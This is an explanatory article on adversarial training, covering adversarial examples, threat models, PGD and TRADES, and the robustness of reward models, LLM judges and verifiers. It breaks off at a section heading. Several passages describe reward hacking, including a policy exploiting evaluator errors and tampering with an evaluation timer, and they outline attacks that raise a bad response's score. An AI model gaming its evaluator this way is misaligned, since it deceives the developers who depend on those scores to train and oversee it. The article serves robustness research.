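# Adversarial training and the design of robust evaluators

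## Adversarial examples and why evaluators face them

Adversarial training hardens a machine-learning model against worst-case inputs. During training, a search procedure looks for the inputs on which the model currently does worst, and the model then trains on those. Computer-vision researchers developed the method in the 2010s for programs that label pictures. Others have since applied it to language models and to evaluators, the models whose scores or verdicts developers use to train another AI system or to select or block its outputs.

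### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of multiplications and additions whose constants, called weights, are set during training. The network assigns each label a probability and returns the most probable label.

The loss measures how wrong that answer was. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training means computing the gradient on a few examples, moving every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeating this many thousands of times.

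The same calculation can be applied to the picture. With the weights held still, the slope of the loss at each pixel shows whether brightening or darkening that pixel would make the network more wrong. An attacker can then shift every pixel slightly in whichever direction increases the loss. The result may be an adversarial example, an input that someone has chosen or altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the correct label has not changed. For example, an altered photograph of a panda still looks like a panda to a person, but the network classifies it as some other animal.

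Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack, whose changes to each picture are limited by a perturbation budget, ε. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255, which lets the attacker move each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that runs the same set of attacks on its entries, lists an ordinarily trained network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. Random guessing would get 10%. The top entry, which was trained adversarially, has a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

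### How researchers found the problem

Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, trace research on adversarial examples to work on spam filters in 2004, ten years before the work on deep neural networks that many papers treat as the start. The 2004 research showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of a spam email would get it past a simple filter and leave it readable. Spammers were doing much the same, misspelling suspicious words and adding innocent ones. When text filters improved, spammers moved the message into an attached image. When filters learned to extract text from images, spammers added noise to the images.

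Gradients made such attacks systematic. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files by counting certain keywords. Deleting content tends to break a PDF, so they let the attacker only add keywords. Five to ten additions were almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear detector, which adds up weighted counts. An attacker without access to the detector did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 sample files. The attack was much less effective against neural networks at first, because their loss surface was so flat in places that the search had no slope to follow. It worked on them too once it also made the files more like legitimate ones.

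Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and for every network and picture they tried, they found a change that was hard to see. In one set of examples, a network labelled pictures of various objects "ostrich". Under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the handwritten digits, a network still classified about half of them correctly, but it got none right after searched-for changes about a sixteenth that size. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including ones trained on different data, so the problem could not be due to a single training run.

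Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a weighted sum to explain why tiny changes to an input can have such a large effect. Suppose the input has n numbers and the weights have average size m. If an attacker moves each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by ε × m × n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so at ε = 8/255 the sum shifts by about 96 times the average weight size, even though each number moves by only about 3% of its range. Random noise shifts the sum much less because its effects mostly cancel. Neural networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave enough like one for the same reasoning to apply.

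Goodfellow and colleagues also made training on attacked inputs practical. Biggio and colleagues had already suggested adding attack samples to the training set, and Szegedy and colleagues had tried it with a slow attack and reported a lower error on ordinary digits. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the slow search with a single gradient step, which was fast enough to repeat against the current version of the network throughout training. Error on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%, which is good evidence that the improvement came from searching for bad cases rather than from adding variety to the training data. The hardened network still misclassified some attacked digits, with an average confidence of 81.4% in those wrong answers.

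More than a decade later, *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the original problem, robustness to small bounded changes, as a "toy" problem that remains largely unsolved. Theorists were still publishing on its causes in 2026, for instance in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*.

### What an evaluator is

Image classifiers mostly label things for people. An evaluator's output goes back into another AI system. There are four common forms.

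- A reward model gives a response a number. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person has marked the better one, by setting the probability that response A beats response B to σ(R(A) − R(B)), where R is the model's score and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, list its uses as a stand-in for human feedback: picking training data, steering reinforcement learning and moderating outputs.
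- An LLM judge is a large language model that a developer has prompted or trained to grade or compare responses. Strong models agreed well with human raters on general quality, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) recounts, and the practice spread. Work on its security lagged: *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found dedicated studies scarce.
- A verifier checks an answer against something fixed, such as unit tests for a program or the known result of a mathematics problem.
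- A safety classifier labels a request or a response as acceptable or not, and the surrounding system blocks what fails.

The policy is the model that the scores train or select. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats reward models, judges and verifiers as one kind of object, a function that turns a prompt and a response into a number and only approximates what the developer cares about. Even when an answer is either right or wrong, as in arithmetic, a verifier that reads only the final answer gives the same score to a sound derivation and to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

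### Optimisation as an attacker

Spam filters have spammers. An evaluator inside a company's own training run may have no enemy at all, and it comes under attack anyway.

The simplest case is best-of-n selection, in which the policy writes n responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 1% of bad answers. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 bad answers passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and for 500 bad answers it is above 99%. Sampling and selection can therefore produce a misleading answer without anyone designing one. *A Coin Flip for Safety* identifies this accumulation of false positives as a neglected threat to safety tests, where it makes an attack method look more successful than it is.

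Suppose a graded score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow bell curves of equal width. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical response is then real quality and half is error, so the selected answers still improve as n grows. Quality can fall only if errors are worse for some kinds of response than for others and the search favours the kinds with worse errors. This happens with learned evaluators. According to Wang and colleagues, strong optimisation moves the policy towards kinds of response that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) concludes that a good fit to existing preference data is not enough when testing a reward model, because the model must be reliable on the kinds of response that optimisation will favour.

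Reinforcement learning goes further than selection because it changes the policy itself. The policy writes responses, the evaluator scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the evaluator mistakenly gives a bad response a high score, the policy becomes more likely to produce similar ones. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found that optimizing a reward model's score too hard, through either selection or reinforcement learning, eventually harms the true objective.

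This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising an evaluator's score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. The problem is older than language models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) describes a boat in a racing game that circled to collect bonus items instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best applicants to look more selective. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) already described a learning system as having "an adversarial relationship with its reward function". In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues made the link to the image work explicit. If a neural network defines the goal and another system must maximise it, the second system has an incentive to find and exploit the first one's errors, much as an attacker does with adversarial examples. They concluded that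 learned reward functions need adversarial robustness and regular tests for loopholes.

The analogy has limits. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) observes that an agent acting in the world cannot give its reward model any input it likes, because it must first bring about the situation that would produce that input. This is a real protection when the agent is a robot, but a weak one when it is a language model, whose output is the evaluator's input. Some reward hacking also involves no misjudged response. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) counts manipulation of the test environment as a separate mechanism, and one of its examples is tampering with the evaluation timer, which a more robust evaluator would not prevent.

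### Where evaluators differ from image classifiers

An attack on an image classifier starts from a real picture and stays within ε of it so that the correct label doesn't change. If the attack turned a cat into a dog, "dog" would be the right answer. A policy can write an entirely new text, so the adversarial examples in the work of Bukharin and colleagues are complete responses that are poor but score highly. Some had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. People can see at once that something is wrong with such a response, which would have disqualified it under the rules for images. Visibility doesn't matter in attacks on evaluators, or in malware, where Hendrycks and colleagues note that a malicious program need not resemble any harmless one so long as the detector lets it through. Robust accuracy at a given ε has no ready equivalent for text, because nobody has a good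 measure of the space of all possible texts.

The correct label is also in dispute. People can easily agree that an image shows a panda, but they disagree about whether a response is helpful or harmful. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) argues that developers align their models to different objectives, with no consensus on the behaviour they want. Researchers often use an LLM judge to decide, which Rando and colleagues call circular. They add that the judges themselves can be attacked, and that people without expertise also struggle to tell whether a dangerous-looking set of instructions would work.

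Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) offer a partial solution in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They take pairs of responses in which annotators have already preferred one, and count an attack as successful when an edited version of the rejected response outscores the chosen one. This method requires no definition of harm, and anyone can check the result, but it inherits any mistakes the annotators made.

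A laboratory attack on a finished classifier runs for a set number of steps, but an evaluator used in reinforcement learning faces an attack that lasts as long as training does. Tamber and colleagues describe the policy being trained as an adaptive adversary. It usually has less information than the attackers of image classifiers, because it receives the evaluator's scores but has no access to its weights. However, it receives a score for every response it writes, and if developers patch the evaluator and resume training, the policy adapts to the patched version. Bukharin and colleagues claim that the only known reliable measure of a reward model's robustness is how long a policy can train against it before reward hacking begins. The onset of reward hacking is itself hard to detect, since human checks are expensive and miss small declines in quality.

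Biggio and Roli had seen the same pattern with spam, where designers who responded only to attacks they had already met always lagged behind new ones. They advised designers to work out which attacks are plausible, simulate them and build countermeasures before deploying the system.

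## Choosing which attacks to defend against

To simulate plausible attacks, a designer first has to write down what the attacker may change, what it knows, how many tries it has and what counts as success. Security researchers call this statement a threat model. In adversarial training, it also determines what the model will learn from, because the search for bad cases covers only the changes that the threat model allows.

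*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) treats the threat model as part of the defence, since nobody can test a claim of robustness without knowing which attacks it covers. If a developer claims that no change to an input below a certain size will fool a classifier, a larger change that fools it doesn't refute the claim, though it may show that the defence has little practical use.

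### Knowledge, tries and success

An attacker with full access, also called white-box access, has the model's weights and can compute gradients. An attacker with access to scores only can submit inputs and see the numbers returned, such as the probability of each label. An attacker with access to verdicts only sees the final decision, such as whether a filter blocked a message. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* adds "no-box" attackers, who know nothing about the model and cannot query it directly.

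Withholding information gives a model only limited protection, because an attacker who sees nothing but its labels can still recover usable gradients by submitting many inputs. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that the attacker knows everything about the defence except small secrets that are easy to replace and that queries can't reveal. A model that withstands an attacker with full access will also withstand one with less, but the reverse doesn't hold.

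A search can find failures that random testing would almost never hit. If a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. The number of times a search is repeated also matters. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, ran most of their attacks from ten random starting points and found that the repeats made the attacks significantly more successful.

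An attacker may want any wrong label or one particular wrong label. A malware author needs a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing when a harmless file is flagged as malicious, so a developer who counts both kinds of error is including one the attacker doesn't care about.

### Measuring the size of a change

For images, researchers usually limit the attacker by capping a norm, which is a single number that measures the size of a change. The list δ holds the change to each colour value. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value in δ. The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is ordinary straight-line distance. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute values. The ball of radius ε contains every change whose norm is at most ε.

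Suppose a picture has four brightness values, each between 0 and 1. One attacker changes all four by 0.03, and another changes a single value by 0.06. Both changes have an ℓ2 norm of 0.06, but their ℓ∞ norms are 0.03 and 0.06. An ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 therefore allows only the first change, while an ℓ2 budget of 0.06 allows both.

The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms of a change can differ more in larger pictures. Moving all 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 picture by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 norm of about 1.66, more than three times the ℓ2 limit of 0.5 that Maini and colleagues used. Moving one number by 0.5 just fits that ℓ2 limit but is nearly 17 times their ℓ∞ limit of 0.03. Each limit allows changes that the other excludes, so robustness within one doesn't guarantee robustness within the other.

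These balls became standard partly because they are easy to search. The best small step follows the gradient's signs for ℓ∞ and the gradient itself for ℓ2, and a change that exceeds the budget is easy to bring back within it. A shared budget also lets laboratories compare results. Small changes usually don't change the correct label, although Carlini and colleagues note that some attacks also appear to fool people who have little time.

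Norms match human vision poorly, however. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but is usually a large change under every norm. A budget also doesn't determine how the change is spread, so attacks with the same ℓ1 budget can look quite different. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the ℓ1 budget fixed and capped the change to any single colour value at 32/255 or less. Across 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success, while the median peak change fell by 80%.

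### Training on one norm and meeting another

Maini and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on attacks from one of three norms, or from all three, and then tested each classifier against attacks from every norm. The last column gives the share of images that a classifier labelled correctly under every attack.

| Training attacks | Clean | ℓ∞ (0.03) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
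| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
| ℓ1 only | 73.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Worst of the three | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| All three, averaged | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| Combined search | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The ℓ∞-trained classifier did well against ℓ2 attacks of this size and badly against ℓ1 attacks. The ℓ1-trained classifier failed even against ℓ1 attacks, because gradient-free attacks succeeded where the gradient attack used in its training had not.

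Training on a union of norms means finding the change in any of the three balls that raises the loss most. The simple approach runs a separate search in each ball and trains on the worst result, or on all three. Maini and colleagues introduced a combined search, in which the attacker tries one step for each norm, keeps the one that raises the loss most, and continues from there. Training with the combined search lowers ℓ∞ robustness by 2.7 points compared with training on ℓ∞ alone, a small drop given that it triples the score in the last column.

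Progress since then has been modest. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) reports 18.23% against all three norms, compared with 15.21% for the combined search. It sends each picture to a mixture of specialised sub-networks. Such scores depend heavily on the chosen budgets. *S2O* (2026), for example, reports results for two sets of budgets, one with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 and the other with 8/255. Headline figures can also hide which norm a model is weakest against. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness on leading CIFAR-10 models.

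### Attacks that nobody trained on

A union of norms still covers only the attacks on the designer's list. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tried to train against every change that people cannot see. Nobody can compute that set exactly, so they used a neural network as a stand-in for human vision and treated two pictures as close if they produced similar activity inside the network. To check the stand-in, they showed people pairs of pictures for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. The network's distances had a correlation of 0.94 with how often people noticed a difference.

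They tested perceptual training on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with five kinds of attack: ℓ∞, ℓ2, warping, recolouring and changes to the picture's compressed JPEG form. A network trained on ℓ∞ attacks scored 55.7% against ℓ∞ but 4.6% against warping, and it classified only 0.5% of pictures correctly under all five attacks. Training on ℓ2 raised the score under all five to 12.3%, and perceptual training raised it to 32.5% without using any of them. However, the perceptually trained network's accuracy on unaltered pictures was 72.6%, against 81.7% for ℓ∞ training, and the strongest perceptual attack cut its accuracy to 2.4%.

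*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang et al., 2019) introduced a benchmark in which defenders may not train on the attacks used to test them. In the expanded version, each attack searches over the settings of a visual effect, such as the brightness of individual snowflakes or the shape of a wood-grain overlay. The score is the average accuracy over eight attacks, which is more lenient than requiring the model to classify an image correctly under all of them. A ResNet-50, a common image network, scored 1.6% with ordinary training. Training on ℓ∞ attacks raised this to 10.0% and training on ℓ2 attacks to 13.9%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 76.1% to about 55%.

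Training against larger perturbations can make a network less robust to other kinds of attack. In the earlier version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), doubling the ℓ∞ training budget from 8 to 16 brightness steps raised the robustness score against ℓ∞ attacks from 82.6 to 89.1, but lowered the average over six other kinds of attack from 42.2 to 37.5. Testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would therefore have favored the network that was less robust to the others on average. Training on ℓ∞ and ℓ2 together took twice the computation of ℓ2 training and raised the average only from 50.7 to 50.9. When the attack is unknown, ℓ2 training is a better default than ℓ∞ training, though a weak one.

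### Do real attackers make small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) objected that most work on defences had little to do with security. They found well over fifty papers that used the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only within a small norm ball. They then sorted attackers by what an attacker can really do.

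- Some must make a change that no one can distinguish from the original.
- Some must preserve particular content, like a pirate streaming a boxing match past a copyright filter. Viewers will put up with obvious cropping.
- Some can use any input that doesn't look suspicious, such as a disguise that gets past both a face-recognition camera and a guard.
- Some can build any input that carries a payload, as spammers and malware authors do.
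- Some have no restriction at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case of an attack that requires the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, the type that most closely matches the standard rules. The usual example was a subtly altered stop sign that fools a self-driving car. They pointed out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

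Carlini and colleagues, including Ian Goodfellow, who also co-wrote the objection, conceded that norm balls are highly limited and do not perfectly match real threats, but defended them as a well-defined minimum test. A model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, though passing it doesn't show that a model would survive them.

This reply is sound for any attacker whose options include the small changes, but the minimum test may still rank models incorrectly. Kaufmann and colleagues found that a large modern network without adversarial training scored 0.0% against ℓ∞ attacks and 19.2% against unforeseen attacks, while the ℓ∞-trained ResNet-50 scored 38.9% and 10.0%. The networks differ in size and design, so this isn't a clean test of the training method. Still, a buyer who compared only ℓ∞ scores would have chosen the model that did worse against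 the unforeseen attacks.

### Changes to text

Attacks on text fall into a few families.

- Character edits insert, delete or swap letters.
- Word edits delete, repeat, reorder or replace words. The search for replacements can use the target model's gradients, or another language model that proposes words to fit the context.
- Paraphrase rewrites a passage while trying to keep its meaning.
- Insertion adds new material, such as an unrelated sentence.

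The number of edits doesn't show whether the original label is still correct. Changing "take two tablets" to "take ten tablets" replaces one word and can make a correct answer dangerous, whereas a paraphrase may replace nearly every word and leave the answer just as good. Quality is also a matter of degree, so a spelling mistake should lower a response's score slightly.

Tamber and colleagues partly avoid this problem by considering which way the score should move. An unrelated sentence shouldn't raise a response's score, so when they insert one into a preferred response, they count any increase as a successful attack. They count a character or word edit as successful only if it reverses the evaluator's ranking of the chosen and rejected responses, which allows for small, reasonable changes in the score. But a word swap could also reverse the ranking by correcting a real mistake, so a careful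 tester would have people read a sample of the successful attacks.

### A threat model for a reward model

Suppose a developer is about to train a chatbot by reinforcement learning against a reward model R. A threat model for R might read as follows.

- The attacker is the policy.
- It may write any text up to the length limit in reply to any training prompt. In the terms of Gilmer and colleagues, its input is unconstrained.
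- It receives scores but has no access to R's weights. When testing R, the developer will nevertheless assume full access, to be on the safe side.
- It has one try for every response it writes. A run of 2,000 updates with 256 responses each gives it 512,000 tries.
- It succeeds when a response that people would reject outscores one that they would choose for the same prompt.

People cannot judge half a million responses, so the developer tests R beforehand on pairs that annotators have already compared. Suppose R scores the chosen response 2.1 and the rejected one 0.4. The formula σ(R(A) − R(B)) then gives about a 15% chance that the rejected response is better. The attack searches over edits to the rejected response and succeeds if it raises that response's score above 2.1. Reaching 1.9 would not be enough, but reaching 2.3 would raise the chance to 55%.

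The search needs a large budget, because Tamber and colleagues found that smaller budgets can make a model look more robust than it is. They score 256 candidates at each step for up to 512 steps, or as many as 131,072 candidates for one response.

However, the ranking test misses some attacks that a policy could exploit during reinforcement learning. An edit that raises a bad response's score from 0.4 to 1.9 doesn't count as a successful attack if the good response still scores higher, but a policy that found the same edit would gain 1.5 points of reward and learn to repeat it. The developer should therefore record how far the scores rose as well as how often the ranking flipped. The test also covers only edits to existing rejected responses, while the policy can write kinds of bad response that appear in no annotated pair.

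## Running the training loop

Once a developer has settled on a threat model, adversarial training becomes an optimisation problem. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss. S is the set of changes the threat model allows, such as the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and E is the average over the data.

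The inner half, the attack, holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change δ that most increases the loss on each input. The outer half, the training, adjusts the weights to minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training is the special case in which S, the set of allowed changes, contains only zero.

If the inner maximum, the worst-case loss on a picture, is below ln 2 (about 0.69), no allowed change can make the classifier mislabel that picture. This is because a classifier that picks a wrong label gives the correct one a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2. But nobody can compute the true maximum for a large network, so practical methods approximate it, and a poor approximation can ruin the training.

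### The one-step attack

The cheapest approximation treats the loss as a straight line near x. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, then

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value between −ε and ε, independently of the others. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ has magnitude ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The best change is therefore δ = ε · sign(g), and the predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gᵢ. Goodfellow and colleagues used this single gradient step in training and called it the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

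A logistic classifier, used here as an example, adds up weighted inputs and compares the sum with zero. For a label y of +1 or −1, its margin is y(w·x) and its loss is ln(1 + e^(−margin)). Developers train reward models with the same loss, using the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses as the margin. Let w = (2, −1), x = (1, 0.5), y = +1 and ε = 0.3.

- On the unaltered input, the margin is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 and the loss is 0.20.
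- The attacker lowers the first number by 0.3 and raises the second by 0.3, which gives the input (0.7, 0.8).
- The margin there is 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 and the loss is 0.44.

The margin fell by 0.9, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. FGSM finds the worst-case perturbation here because the loss depends only on the weighted sum, and no other change within the budget lowers that sum further. *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack* (Haldar and Song, 2023) derives the same result for linear regression.

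The next step is to train on the attacked input. The gradient of the loss with respect to w is −0.354 × (0.7, 0.8), where 0.354 is the probability the classifier gives to the wrong label. One step with a learning rate of 1 changes w to about (2.25, −0.72). The margin on the unaltered input rises to 1.89. An attacker can reduce it by 0.3 × (2.25 + 0.72) = 0.89, so the worst-case margin is about 1.0 and the worst-case loss is 0.31.

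An ordinary update, computed at the unaltered input, would have raised the worst-case margin only to 0.80. The update at the attacked input does better partly because the gradient is larger there and partly because of its direction. It lowers the sum of the absolute weights from 3 to 2.96, whereas the ordinary update raises the sum to 3.09 and so lets the attacker do more damage.

### Taking several smaller steps

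A neural network's loss is curved, so the slope at the original picture may be a poor guide a short distance away, and one full-length step can jump over the worst inputs. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes shorter steps and recomputes the slope after each:

x_next = Π( x_now + α · sign(g) )

The step size is α, and Π is the projection, which moves the result to the nearest point in the allowed set. The attack is called projected gradient descent even though it increases the loss, because increasing the loss is the same as decreasing its negative.

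For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection is clipping. If a colour value starts at 100 and the budget is 8, the value must stay between 92 and 108. Four upward steps of size 2 take it to 108. A fifth takes it to 110, and the projection brings it back to 108. A second clip keeps every value within the brightness range.

Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 using seven attack steps of size 2 and a budget of 8. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1, they used 40 steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. In both cases the total distance exceeds the budget, so the attack can reach the edge of the ball and move along it. They started each search from a random point in the ball and saw no benefit in restarting during training, because each picture gets a new starting point the next time it is used.

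The whole loop is short:

```
for each pass over the training set:
    for each batch of inputs x with labels y:
        δ ← a random point in the allowed set
        repeat K times:
            g ← gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ ← δ + α · sign(g)
            δ ← the nearest point to δ in the allowed set
        θ ← θ − η · (gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ)
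```

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training update, so training with seven attack steps per update takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and training with ten takes about eleven times as much.

These settings have barely changed. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, still use ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They aim to save memory when adapting a network already trained on ordinary images. In one such network, 5% of the weights accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. Updating only the weights with the largest gradients gave higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 than updating all of them, though on two other networks it only came close. The method saves no computation because it still calculates every gradient.

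### Why the loop follows the worst-case loss

When the loop updates the weights, it treats δ as fixed, even though new weights would change the best attack. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut. If the loss varies smoothly with the weights and a single change δ* attains the maximum, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss with δ held at δ*. After a small update, the attacker could gain by adjusting δ*, but that gain is negligible compared with the change in loss at the old δ*.

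In the logistic example, the worst-case margin is w·x − ε(|w₁| + |w₂|), and its gradient with respect to w is x − ε · sign(w) = (0.7, 0.8). This gradient equals the attacked input, which confirms that a step computed at that input is a step on the worst-case loss.

Neural networks violate the theorem's conditions. Many contain units that output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it, which puts kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argue that training will practically never land exactly on a kink. PGD also tends to find a local maximum instead of the global one. The update then lowers the loss at the attack PGD found, which helps against an attacker who searches only nearby, but perhaps not against the true worst case. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes a case where a wrong inner solution gives a gradient of zero, so training cannot proceed.

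Even when an attack finds the highest possible loss, the resulting update can increase the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training*, showed this with a counterexample to the corollary that Mądry and colleagues drew from the theorem. The problem arises when several attacks tie for the highest loss. Suppose two attacks on one picture both give a loss of 1, and an update computed at the first lowers its loss to 0.5 but raises the second's to 1.3. The worst-case loss has risen, although the update followed the gradient at a worst-case attack. Latorre and colleagues designed a corrected update that handles ties. On common network designs, however, plain PGD training still does better, and they say that current theory cannot explain why. The evidence for the loop is therefore mainly experimental.

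### The 2017 experiments

To check whether PGD comes close to the true maximum, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images. The end points were about as far apart as random points in the ball, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. They conjectured that a network that resists PGD would resist any attack that relies only on gradients.

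"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" acknowledges that an input with a much higher loss might still exist where gradients seldom lead. Restarting the attack can also help even when the runs reach similar losses, because a slightly higher loss is enough to change the answer for an image close to the boundary between two labels. The paper's MNIST network classified 93.2% of digits correctly under one attack run of 40 steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps.

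Robust networks also had to be larger. A simple boundary that separates the training pictures may still cut through the boxes of allowed changes around them, and a boundary that avoids every box has to bend more. Mądry and colleagues found that a small network could learn to classify unaltered digits well, but when they trained it on PGD attacks, it gave every digit the same label. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised clean accuracy from 79.4% to 87.3%, and accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.7% to 45.8%.

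The wider CIFAR-10 network gave these results with a budget of 8/255:

| Training inputs | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| FGSM attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD attacks, 7 steps | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

That 46% was a large advance in 2017, though RobustBench's top entry now scores far higher. The 89% on MNIST is partly due to the dataset, whose digits are almost entirely black or white. The robust network learned to threshold brightness at a few levels, which removes small changes to dark pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built similar features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD made it misclassify every test picture.

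### TRADES and its weight β

The basic loop trains only on attacked pictures. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, observed that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it already mislabels the unaltered picture, or it labels that picture correctly but an allowed change takes it across the boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

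L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x), f(x + δ) )

Here f(x) is the network's list of label probabilities, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one such list is from another. The first term rewards correct labels on unaltered pictures. The second penalises any shift in the network's output caused by an allowed change to a picture. It does not depend on the correct label, so a developer can also compute it on unlabelled pictures.

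Suppose a network assigns a picture of a cat probabilities of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the attack shifts these to 0.6 and 0.4. The first term is −ln 0.9, or 0.11. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or 0.23. The penalty, which is β times the divergence, is about twice the first term when β = 1 and about 13 times as large when β = 6, even though the attacked picture still gets the right label.

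The attack also changes, because it now maximizes the shift in output instead of the loss. At the unaltered picture the divergence is zero, its lowest possible value, so the gradient there is also zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore start the search from a copy of the picture with a little random noise added.

Raising β costs clean accuracy and buys robustness at a worsening rate. Zhang and colleagues measured both on CIFAR-10, using a medium-sized network and a 20-step attack:

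| β | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

Raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and reduces clean accuracy by about 4. Raising it from 3 to 5 adds only 1 point of robust accuracy and reduces clean accuracy by about 2. On a larger network with β = 6, TRADES scored 56.61% under attack, compared with 47.04% for the network of Mądry and colleagues, but its clean accuracy was 2.4 points lower. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) notes that researchers still use TRADES as a standard baseline.

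### One-step training and its sudden collapse

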